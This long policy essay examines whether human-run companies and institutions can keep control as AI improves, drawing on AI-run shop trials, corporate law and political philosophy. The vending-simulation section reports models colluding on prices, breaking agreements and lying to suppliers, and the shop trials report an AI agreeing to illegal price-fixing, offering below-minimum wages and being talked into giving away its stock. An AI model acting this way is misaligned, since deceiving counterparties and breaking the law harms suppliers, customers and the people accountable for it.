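Liability makes errors more expensive for the company. A family that loses a house because of a wrongly refused loan might be $20,000 worse off, while the lender loses only $3,000 in profit. If the courts make the lender pay for the family's loss too, each error costs the lender $23,000, and reviewing the original system's decisions becomes worthwhile. Reviewing the better model's decisions still isn't, because it costs more than all the harm it prevents. Anyone who still wants that review must have a reason other than catching mistakes.

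A legal duty to review every decision would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping review, as long as the law applied to all of them. Enforcement would have to be strict. If inspectors caught one in every thousand unreviewed decisions, the fine for each would have to exceed $5,000 to make breaking the law unprofitable. The lender could also comply cheaply by paying someone to click "approve" every few seconds.

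Reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly reverses one in every thousand correct decisions adds about as many errors as she removes from the original system's work. With the better model, wrongly reversing one in ten thousand has the same effect. At these rates, review has no benefit, however expensive errors are.

Human review is more likely to be worth its cost at the top of a company than in the middle. A board might make only ten major decisions a year, and a bad merger can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a very small chance of preventing one would pay for a careful review. But the directors have to be able to spot the bad merger, which gets harder as the AI system's reasoning surpasses theirs.

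### Shops with an AI manager

Nobody has yet shown that an AI-run company can beat a human-run one. In one of the best-documented trials, which began in 2025, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while staff of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, filled the shelves.

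The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. Anthropic still thought that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon, because in some cases an AI manager only has to do the job as well as people at a lower cost.

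For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added a customer database and a display of what each item had cost. The follow-up report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), found that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared and that the business had expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It had many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

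People also had to keep the business out of trouble. The two AI systems were ready to agree on a price for onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. The shopkeeper tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic invited reporters from The Wall Street Journal to test the system, they talked it into giving away its entire stock.

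Andon Labs has since moved on to shops open to the public. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop missed that forecast. By September only $60,000 was left, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found the shop empty of customers on a sunny afternoon and had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone, although a human clerk was at the counter.

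The clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview that Slashdot also quotes, that he almost felt he ran the store himself while the AI kept a checklist. Luna's best-known decision fits his description. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, though it had forgotten the policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

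A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm is doing no better. Its AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs in the first week although the café has no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported fewer than ten customer purchases on most days in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days the AI's running costs matched or exceeded the takings.

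These results are weak evidence about competition, because Andon Labs had no human-run shop with the same budget for comparison, and many new cafés lose money. AI is also poorly suited to running shops. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to pick it up. An AI managing a company that sold only software would not have such problems.

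Simulations remove the physical work. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and has to deal with hostile suppliers and delays. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the headline score is the average of five of these one-year runs. Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

In a competitive version this summer, Claude Opus 5, GPT‑5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. They soon began coordinating prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT‑5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reported that Claude had broken 11 agreements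 and lied to suppliers.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because it's harder to earn $63,000 when sharing customers with two rivals. The winner's methods are more informative than its balance. Price-fixing is illegal in the United States, and lying to suppliers can amount to fraud. A real company that behaved this way might win customers for a year and then lose everything in court, but only if its conduct were discovered and there were someone to sue.

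### Who has to be human?

Andon Labs' San Francisco shop has somebody to sue. The company's founders signed the lease, according to a Business Insider report quoted by Slashdot. An AI system cannot legally rent a building or employ a barista itself, so it has to act through a company, and the law requires a company to involve some people.

Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires every corporate director to be human. Britain requires at least one human director. Directors may delegate most of their work, but they still owe the company duties of care and loyalty. Delaware's courts also expect them to make a good-faith effort to monitor the business, so a director who never asked what the AI was doing would risk a lawsuit.

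These rules guarantee formal control but not effective control. Three directors could meet four times a year, read a report that the AI system had written about itself, ask a few questions and approve everything. They might well satisfy the law, even though they couldn't run the company themselves.

Owners face fewer requirements than directors. One company can own another, and usually the chain ends with people, or with a charity or government that people run. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that it doesn't have to. His method uses a limited liability company, an American form of business whose founders can write most of its internal rules. The founder writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain piece of software decides, gives the company some money and resigns as its only member. Because the company is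 a legal person, even though the software isn't, it could own property, sign contracts and go to court with no human members.

The arrangement is weakest after the founder leaves. Under a model statute adopted by several states, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern thinks the founder could override this rule in the operating agreement, or set up two companies that own each other. Other lawyers, including Matthew Scherer, doubt that courts would accept a reading that legislators plainly never intended. A legislature could also prevent such companies with one sentence requiring a human member. Such a company would also struggle to open a bank account, because American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a business customer.

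In his August post, Ball proposed a principle he calls "bounded legibility", which would rule out Bayern's company. Under this principle, an AI system's high-stakes actions that affect bystanders' property or physical wellbeing should be traceable to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. But an AI-run company with one human owner, who accepts responsibility for everything and decides nothing, could arguably meet this standard. The principle ensures that somebody is answerable, which is less than the human primacy Ball defends.

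### Could human-run companies hold out?

Customers' preference for dealing with people does little to protect human managers, though it is the most familiar reason to expect human-run companies to last. Someone who enjoys chatting with a barista at the Stockholm café may not know or care that an AI ordered the eggs.

Trust between businesses may matter more. A hospital that buys ventilators wants to know that the supplier will still help when one fails. Journalists easily tricked Anthropic's AI-run shop out of its stock, which would worry any supplier that sold on credit. A chain of AI-run shops could also make the same mistake everywhere at once, because one model might run them all. Anthropic raised a similar concern about agents built on similar models. Human managers make mistakes too, but someone trying to trick them usually has to fool them one at a time. Human managers' advantage will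 shrink if models become harder to fool, and companies can reduce the risk of identical mistakes by using several different models.

Accountability also favours people, because a manager can lose her career or go to prison and an AI system can't. Fear of these penalties keeps some managers honest and gives customers and regulators confidence in the rest. But customers who mainly want compensation will be content with a company that has enough money or good insurance. An AI-run company's owner could also face prison, which would give the owner a strong reason to monitor the company.

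Regulation can preserve human jobs by requiring a named person to sign a set of accounts or approve a drug. Such a rule could keep people in those jobs even if AI became much better at the work. But it would need continued political support, and companies that could save money without it would have a reason to lobby for its repeal.

Finally, owners may prefer to run their own companies. How long they can afford to do so depends on their profits. Suppose a family firm spends $92 to make goods that it sells for $100, and an AI-run rival makes the same goods for $87. If the rival cuts its price to $95, the family can match it and still make $3 on each sale. If the rival's costs fall to $75 and it charges $85, the family would lose $7 on each sale by matching it. If a company has outside shareholders, they could sell it to someone willing to replace its managers even before it starts losing money.

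Some human-run companies would probably survive, as furniture makers who work by hand have survived factories. Their survival isn't enough for Ball's purposes, because people would no longer direct the economy if they ran the craft workshops while AI systems ran the banks, power companies and supermarkets.

### What would happen to liberal principles?

Ball's concession is about a harder case, where AI-run companies obey the law and win by offering better goods at lower prices. If they won only by cheating, governments could stop them by enforcing laws that liberals already support.

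Liberals usually defend free competition by arguing that it makes companies serve their customers. If AI-run companies were better, competition would still do that, but it would also take companies out of human hands. To save human managers, a government would have to handicap their AI rivals, perhaps with a special tax. Shoppers would then pay more, as they did when medieval guilds kept outsiders from a trade. Ball wrote in August that law should "level the playing field" wherever possible and empower individuals and small organisations, but a level playing field would let AI-run companies win if they really were better.

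Freedom of contract presupposes that people roughly know what they are agreeing to. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded goods for the company's employees without asking for their approval after the market opened. Delegation on this scale is harmless, but it would be harder to say what someone had consented to if her agent spent years negotiating her rent, salary and insurance with other people's agents. A law could require her to approve each bargain, but that would take away her freedom to delegate.

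Private property normally includes the right to choose who runs one's business, so keeping people in charge would mean forbidding an owner to appoint an AI as manager even if she thinks it would do the job best. She could appeal to one of Ball's own principles, that people should keep their autonomy in using AI even if that means somewhat less security and growth. But letting her appoint an AI may also weaken one of the reasons for having private property. Liberals value property partly because it gives people control over a piece of the world, and an owner who can't follow what her company is doing has little control over it, even if she still receives its income.

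Enforcement would weaken limited government. A signature on a form doesn't show who made a decision, so inspectors would have to read internal messages and question managers in every kind of business. Ball accepts collective action against a small class of serious AI risks but wants it to be "as narrow and modest as possible", which inspecting the whole economy would not be. Letting AI run companies also threatens limited government, if a state that can fund itself from those companies no longer needs its citizens' consent.

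Even so, Ball may exaggerate when he talks of tenets going "out the window". Liberal countries already ban child labour, set minimum wages, break up monopolies and license surgeons. A rule that a person must approve every mass dismissal would fit well enough with these. Such rules would severely strain those tenets if they had to cover every trade permanently and cost more each year as AI improved. A country that adopted them would also have to keep out cheaper goods from countries that hadn't, or its own companies would close.

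### Signs that the concession is coming true

The proper comparison for an AI-run company is a human-run company that also uses AI, because Ball's hope depends on people using AI to expand their abilities while staying in charge. One profitable AI-run company would prove little, since badly run companies sometimes make money too. A good experiment might use twenty new shops with equal budgets and similar sites. AI systems would run ten of them, and human managers with access to the same systems would run the others. The accounts would have to include the cost of the AI and every hour that people spent correcting its mistakes.

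Such trials are becoming easier to arrange. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously", and opened a waiting list for businesses that want to try it. But owners who volunteer may differ from other owners, so their results may not apply to other companies.

In ordinary business, the clearest sign would be companies dropping human approval to keep up with competitors that had already dropped it. This would support the concession only if it happened in several industries and continued for years, and if the companies without human approval were making lawful profits rather than relying on investors' money. Insurers might notice the change early, because their business depends on predicting which companies are likely to fail. If they began to charge a company more because people still approved its decisions, Ball would have good reason to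 think his condition had been met.

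## Why should people stay in charge if machines decide better?

If human approval one day only slowed companies down and added mistakes, there would be no business case for keeping people in charge, and only a moral case could replace it. Ball thinks there is one. He told his Harvard audience that he rejects the "forfeiture of human primacy", but The Harvard Crimson quoted no reason. He comes closest to giving a reason in the August launch post, where he wrote that no amount of discovery, progress or growth is worth the loss of long-run individual autonomy.

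"No amount" is a very strong phrase, because scientific discovery includes cures. Ball would apparently turn down a cure for cancer if accepting it meant permanent rule by machines. The word "long-run" makes this position easier to defend, since people who keep control may find the cure later anyway, and giving up control for good can't be undone if it turns out badly. Ball does accept smaller sacrifices of autonomy. He says in the same post that a society has the wrong balance of power if any malicious individual can easily harm millions, which implies some limits on what people may do with AI.

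But his reason is about individuals, while human primacy is about institutions. An AI government could let a town's residents choose their own work, religion and friends, yet give them no way to vote it out. They would have plenty of individual autonomy but no primacy. The philosopher Philip Pettit connects the two in *Republicanism* (1997), arguing that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could. The town's residents would be in a similar position, since they would keep their freedoms only as long as the government allowed it. Ball doesn't cite Pettit, but he quotes James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can restrain power, and an AI government's written promise to respect its citizens' freedom would be such a barrier.

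### Why good decisions may not be enough

John Stuart Mill discussed almost the same problem in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). People commonly said that despotism would be the best form of government if they could be sure of a good despot. Mill imagined a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything well. He thought this ruler's subjects would become passive, because few people think hard about public questions when their thoughts will change nothing. Mill therefore judged a government partly by how well it manages public business and partly by whether it improves its citizens' abilities. An AI government might manage public business better than any human government and still let its citizens' abilities decline.

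Some evidence supports Mill's view. John Gastil and colleagues, in *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), compared American jurors' voting records before and after their trials. People who had seldom voted were more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury. This supports keeping people involved somewhere, but a country could keep its juries and school boards while AI systems made the larger decisions.

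Mill was also less of a democrat than this argument suggests. He wanted educated people to have extra votes, and he thought a large elected assembly was unfit to administer anything. He drew a "radical distinction" between controlling the business of government and doing it, and wanted Parliament to leave the doing to trained officials. His reasons for that division would apply equally if the officials were machines.

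In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which these are, but he denies that their knowledge gives them a right to rule. He calls inferring such a right from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but she has no right to make him eat it. According to Estlund, power over people needs a justification acceptable from all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. They would presumably also disagree about which AI system was wise.

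Estlund's argument rules out an AI system taking power on the grounds that it knows best, but it allows an elected legislature to give an AI system power, as legislatures already do with central banks. Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters, since he holds that democracy owes part of its authority to its tendency to decide better than chance would.

The philosopher John Danaher applied this debate to computers in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). Algocracy is government in which algorithms make or structure the decisions. Danaher is willing to assume that the algorithms decide well, but he thinks a public decision is legitimate only if people can take part in making it and understand the reasons for it. An algorithm may succeed by using patterns too complicated for anyone to follow, which makes its decisions hard for citizens to contest. He discusses several remedies, including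 human review, improvements to people's mental abilities and a personal AI partner for each citizen, but doubts that any would be enough.

Ball's "man expanded" resembles the remedies that Danaher doubted. If an agency refused someone a benefit, she could ask her own AI system to explain why. If she couldn't judge the explanation either, she would have to trust her own system as well as the agency's. Her system would still help her, because she would at least learn when the two systems disagreed.

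Letting people contest decisions can also expose bad ones. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year and demanded money from people whose earnings had varied from one fortnight to the next. Recipients, lawyers and journalists disputed the debts for years. The government conceded in court in 2019 that one debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000. Robodebt used crude arithmetic, so it is not evidence about an AI system that outperforms officials. But an agency that stopped hearing complaints because its error rate was low would soon have trouble telling whether the rate had risen.

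### The case for letting machines decide

If we accept any of these arguments, somebody has to put up with worse decisions, and it is often a person who had no say in the matter. Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year. Its staff get 8,000 wrong, and an AI system would get 2,000 wrong. Keeping the staff in charge would then mean 6,000 more errors a year, some of which would leave sick people unable to pay their rent. It would be hard to justify a mistaken refusal to one of those people on the grounds that making the decision developed a caseworker's faculties.

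People already accept algorithms in life-and-death decisions. When a donated kidney becomes available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could receive it. Committees write the ranking rules after public comment, and few people would rather have surgeons decide each case by phone.

People also defer to experts all the time. In a New York Times column in October, Ezra Klein imagined a button that would bring new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery, but would permanently end human control. *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) reports that Klein was inclined not to press it, because AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity". His most vivid example was his father, a mathematician. OpenAI's systems had solved the central problems of his father's field in an afternoon. Fondacaro replies that Klein is describing a loss felt at the top of the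 intellectual hierarchy, and that most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do.

Fondacaro is right about most individuals. A patient already has to trust her surgeon's reasoning. This is fairly safe because other surgeons can follow that reasoning and tell a court if their colleague was careless. She would lose this protection if nobody could follow the reasoning, even though she would understand no less than she does now.

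Delegation can be a free choice. A woman who hires an accountant is using her autonomy, and a country whose voters hand its benefits system to AI is arguably using its own. It would be odd to forbid this in the name of self-government. Mill suggested a limit in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that freedom does not include the right to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom meant to justify it. By the same reasoning, voters may delegate a great deal, but not the power to reverse the delegation. A permanent handover would also bind later generations, who had no vote on it.

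The best defence of a permanent handover is that the alternatives are worse. The man from the AI lab whom Teslo met called rule by a benevolent AI "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. If those were the only two possibilities, almost anyone would agree with him. Mowshowitz points to a third, not building superintelligence, and Ball believes there is a fourth, in which people build it and stay in control. The moral argument for a handover therefore depends heavily on a factual claim about which futures are possible.

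### What would the agency give up?

The benefits agency could hand its work to AI in ways that require people to give up more or less. Its caseworkers might keep effective control of claims, or only the formal right to decide them. The delegation is revocable if the agency could take the work back without more expense or disruption than it could bear.

| How the agency works | Control over claims | Could it take the work back? |
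|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers study the AI system's drafts and change some, and enough of them can do the job without it | Effective | Yes |
| Caseworkers approve each draft in seconds, but the agency keeps trained staff in reserve | Formal only | Yes |
| A few specialists can explain and reverse any decision, but they could never process all the claims themselves | Effective | Not in practice |
| Caseworkers approve each draft in seconds, and nobody remembers how to do the job | Formal only | Not in practice |

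The agency might make 2,000 errors a year under any of these arrangements, so we can't judge which is acceptable by counting errors. If caseworkers approve drafts in seconds but trained staff remain in reserve, people have given up effective control over individual claims, but legislators can still change the rules, order an audit and cancel the system. This is close to Mill's division between controlling and doing, and it is compatible with human primacy. Once nobody remembers how to do the job, the minister may still have all her legal powers, but using them to cancel the system would leave claimants without money for months.

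An agency can slide from one arrangement to another without anyone choosing it, because skills fade. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* found signs of fading skills among Polish doctors who had begun using AI to look for growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one potentially cancerous growth in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence over society, and lost skills are one way a reversible decision could become irreversible.

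Counting errors also requires someone to decide first what an error is. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how private insurers in the Medicare programme use algorithms to approve or refuse care. A newer federal scheme rewards companies that use AI to quickly reject requests for "wasteful" treatment. They point out that officials could equally use AI to speed up approval of necessary treatment. An AI system may be better than a person at judging whether a claim meets the rules, but how generous the rules should be is partly a question of values, and Estlund's objection is strongest there.

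Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar distinction in November, after *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on a debate about whether people should willingly step aside. He replied that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reads him as separating whether machines should govern people from how much work and decision-making they should take over. She adds that the industry finds these questions increasingly hard to separate. They are hard to separate at the benefits agency because, if a system decides every claim, people may in time no longer understand the rules well enough to rewrite them, leaving only the system able to do so.

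### Would AI successors be a loss?

Some people would welcome the end of human primacy. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called future machines our "mind children", the title of his 1988 book. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time. Later the machines would seek their own fortunes, like children, while humans, their aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought very little had to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

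Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from trial and reward, made a more explicit argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. He said humanity has no single authority or agreed view of how the world should be run. He expects researchers to work out how intelligence works and to go beyond the human level, and he says the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed us. He sees this as a great transition in the history of the universe, from life that copies itself to minds designed by other minds. He thinks people can choose to regard those minds as their offspring and be proud of them.

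The comparison with children is partly fair, since parents do accept that their children will run the world one day and will disagree with them about how to do it. But parents don't normally lose their vote when a child turns 18. Sutton also predicts who will hold power, but being right about that wouldn't show that the result is good. To argue that it is, he relies on the value of intelligence itself, and someone who cares more about the people alive today may disagree.

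Ball once made a claim much like Sutton's first step. He denied that any "we" decides where technology is going, since "History does not unfold by show of hands," in a newsletter essay quoted by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he is a board member. The institute adds that he didn't mean people have no say. Still, if humanity has never directed its own history, it isn't obvious what primacy it could forfeit. Ball could answer that millions of people pursuing separate plans amount to human direction, much as English belongs to its speakers although nobody is in charge of it. This is a good answer, but it makes the remedy harder, because his August post calls on humanity to settle these questions collectively.

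An admirer of Moravec might also ask why the beings in charge should be human. An essay in Commonweal describes a "posthumanist consensus" that the idea of "the human" no longer offers reliable guidance on what we ought to do. Ball can answer without claiming that people are superior. The people of a small country can object to being ruled by a wiser neighbour without thinking themselves better, because they have their own lives to lead and want a say in the laws they live under.

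### If AI systems have interests of their own

That reply would be weaker if AI systems had lives of their own to lead. A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake, as it does for a dog but not for a bicycle. Mill argued that people's interests are safe only if those people can defend them. If an AI system could suffer, his argument would support giving it some say in how it is governed, and permanent human rule over it would begin to resemble the good despotism he rejected.

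Moral status alone wouldn't entitle AI to govern, since babies have it and can't vote. Giving AI political equality with people would also make it very hard to keep people in charge. A company could make a million copies of a system the night before an election, and if each copy had a vote, together they could decide the result.

Nobody knows whether any AI system has moral status. Anthropic calls the moral status of its Claude models "deeply uncertain" in the constitution that describes how they should behave. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argued in an August 2025 essay, "We must build AI for people; not to be a person", that there is no evidence that today's systems are conscious. He fears that systems that only seem conscious will persuade many people to campaign for AI rights, and he wants developers to avoid making AI seem conscious.

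A recent paper from the non-profit Center for AI Safety proposes to "neutralize" AI systems by removing any grounds for claiming they might deserve rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, calls this a terrible mistake that would harm capability and alignment and set AI systems against people. He argues that anyone who doesn't want AI systems to have rights should consider designing them differently or not building them. Designing a system that never has interests wrongs nobody, but removing interests from a system that already has them may seriously harm it.

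Moral status is just as important to the case for AI successors. If Moravec's "mind children" feel nothing, they could fill the galaxy with science and engineering that nobody is there to enjoy.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

The agency could test whether its AI system makes fewer errors than its staff by having both decide the same claims and independent experts check the results. It could measure effective control by planting errors in the drafts and counting how many the caseworkers catch. Researchers could test Mill's prediction by following citizens in places that delegate more and less to AI, but by the time the answer was clear, some of those places might find it hard to go back. Evidence about moral status is harder to get, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness and a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has them.

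No trial could show how many wrong refusals should be accepted to keep people in charge. Two legislators might agree on all the figures about the benefits agency and still vote differently. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published twelve days after Ball's essay, makes a similar choice when it cites human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit could mean giving up some discoveries, and people who value control less may reasonably think that too great a loss.

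Surveys can at least measure what people would choose. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says a handover is extremely unpopular with the public, though he cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports one. On Estlund's view, public opposition matters even though it doesn't show that an AI government would decide badly, because it suggests many reasonable people could not accept such a government's claim to rule them.

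## What could keep institutions under human control?

Ball offers an alternative to the silent consensus for both individuals and institutions. At Harvard, he urged people to use AI to do more while still making their own decisions. In the August launch post, he set out principles for dividing power among governments, companies and citizens.

### Can AI make "a man expanded"?

The Harvard Crimson quoted Ball's hope that people would become "a man expanded", but quoted no test of whether someone has managed it. A head teacher who gets a timetable from an AI system in ten minutes has saved time, but she is expanded in Ball's sense only if she can also see why the system put every maths lesson after lunch, and can move the lessons if she disagrees. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* noted a related written argument by Ball and the policy writer Anton Leicht for betting on human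 agency as AI disrupts work.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published an analysis in Nature Human Behaviour that pooled 106 experiments on whether people do better with AI than without it. The experiments had been published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people using AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer above about 74% of the unaided group. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

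Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended heavily on which was better to begin with. In one experiment, people working alone classified 81% of bird photographs correctly and the AI 73%, while people using the AI reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and people using the AI 69%. Someone who knows birds can tell when to ignore the AI, but someone who is poor at spotting fake reviews will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

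This pattern is awkward for Ball, because he expects AI to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. Most tasks would then resemble the hotel reviews, and people would make the result worse by taking part. But the experiments are old, and few used anything like today's chatbots. Only about a tenth of the results came from tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, and teams of humans and AI seemed to do better on those.

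A newer experiment on creative work, "The Cybernetic Teammate" (2025), is more encouraging. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at the household goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff mostly proposed technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared. An engineer who can think through the marketing of a detergent with AI is a fair example of a man expanded. But the experiment covered only one day's work on ideas, and the company's managers still decided what to make.

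Results are worse when people don't know what to ask. In a trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. When AI models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. People left out important symptoms and didn't always recognise the right answer among the model's suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But even a capable AI adviser may still be of little help to a citizen who can't describe her problem.

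The way people use AI also affects what they learn. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported in January 2026 on 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those without one averaged 67%. Among the AI users, people who asked it to explain things did much better than people who had it write the code. Those who asked for explanations came closest to Ball's ideal, but an employer who pays by the finished task gives engineers little reason to do so.

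These experiments support Ball's important point that AI often makes people more capable. They give less support to the idea that people can keep improving decisions once AI is better than they are at making them. The head teacher would then need another reason to keep her authority, such as her right to decide what the school is for.

### Why a signature can become a formality

Many organisations plan to stay in control by having a person approve whatever an AI system proposes, but an approval is a real decision only if the person might have refused. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches, too quickly to have studied each one. Cigna said the program was a simple sorting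 tool, not AI, and that it sped up payments.

Suppose a conscientious caseworker checks 200 files a day and the AI system makes one mistake in every thousand. She will come across about one mistake a week, and her care will make no difference to the other 999 files. She probably also has to write a justification when she disagrees with the system, but only has to click when she agrees. If she overrules it and turns out to be wrong, her manager will want to know why. After a few months of this, most people would read less closely.

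Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania measured this kind of deference in experiments reported in 2026. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and let some of them consult a chatbot secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing reduced the effect but did not remove it. Puzzles don't closely resemble a job that someone has done for twenty years, so experts may defer less.

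Lawmakers have mostly assumed that reviewers will do better than this. In a 2022 paper, the scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight those policies expect. He thought such policies could make matters worse, because an agency can use the promise of human review to justify adopting a flawed system. The reviewer may also take the blame when the system fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone," because the nearest person absorbs the responsibility for a system she barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

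Organisations can make human approval more than a formality. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own decision first or wait before seeing the advice, though participants liked these designs least. An agency could use these designs for its most serious cases, give reviewers enough time, and let them stop the system without asking permission. It would have to accept delays and expenses that its competitors might avoid.

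Even a well-designed approval process protects only one decision at a time. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue in their draft paper, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, that civic institutions such as universities, courts and the press work through relationships between people, who cooperate, explain themselves and challenge one another. They fear that AI will wear down expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people. A junior judge, for example, learns partly by arguing with colleagues about difficult cases. If every judge argues with an AI system instead, each may write better judgments while the court gradually stops training new judges. AI hasn't yet destroyed any such institution, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence. But Hartzog and Silbey identify a weakness in Ball's hope, because expanding what each member of an institution can do doesn't necessarily preserve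 the institution.

Demanding that somebody in charge understand everything, however, would be too strict. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect advanced AI to be plural and social rather than a single giant mind. They also point out that institutions have long done more than any one participant could understand. A minister, for example, relies on officials who each follow part of a national budget, and on auditors who can expose their mistakes, without following every calculation herself. Whether people can control institutions full of AI therefore depends a good deal on how they arrange the checks, which is the subject of Ball's launch post.

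### The six principles

In the post, Ball listed six principles to guide his team's work. In shortened form, they are:

1. People should keep their autonomy and opportunities in using AI, even at some cost to security and economic growth.
2. That autonomy depends on individuals taking responsibility when they misuse the technology.
3. A small class of serious risks needs collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible.
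4. Wherever possible, law should strengthen individuals and small organisations instead of centralising power.
5. Human institutions should keep primacy in directing world affairs, even if they come to look alien to us.
6. New mechanisms should allow people to trace high-stakes AI actions to a responsible person or human-controlled organisation, without giving up privacy.

Ball admits that the principles conflict with one another. A $2 million safety test would be a minor expense for OpenAI but would ruin a ten-person company, so collective action against a serious risk can easily centralise power. Ball promised that his team would explain concretely how to balance the principles. Until it does, the principles are closer to a list of concerns than a plan, and two people could accept all six and still disagree about nearly every bill.

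Ball bases these principles on an argument about the American Founders. He notes that they described politics in the language of Newton's physics, using terms such as orbits, spheres and attractive forces. The bodies in a solar system are unequal, with moons circling planets and planets circling a sun. Similarly, he argues, the Founders accepted that some people and institutions would be powerful, and tried to set them against one another so that none could dominate. With AI, he likewise accepts strong companies and governments, provided that others can check them.

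He therefore rejects the most radical decentralisation, which would give everyone the strongest AI, including people who want to do mass harm. But he also thinks society would get the balance wrong if individuals lacked broad access to their tools and control over them, or if one company or a few controlled the economy.

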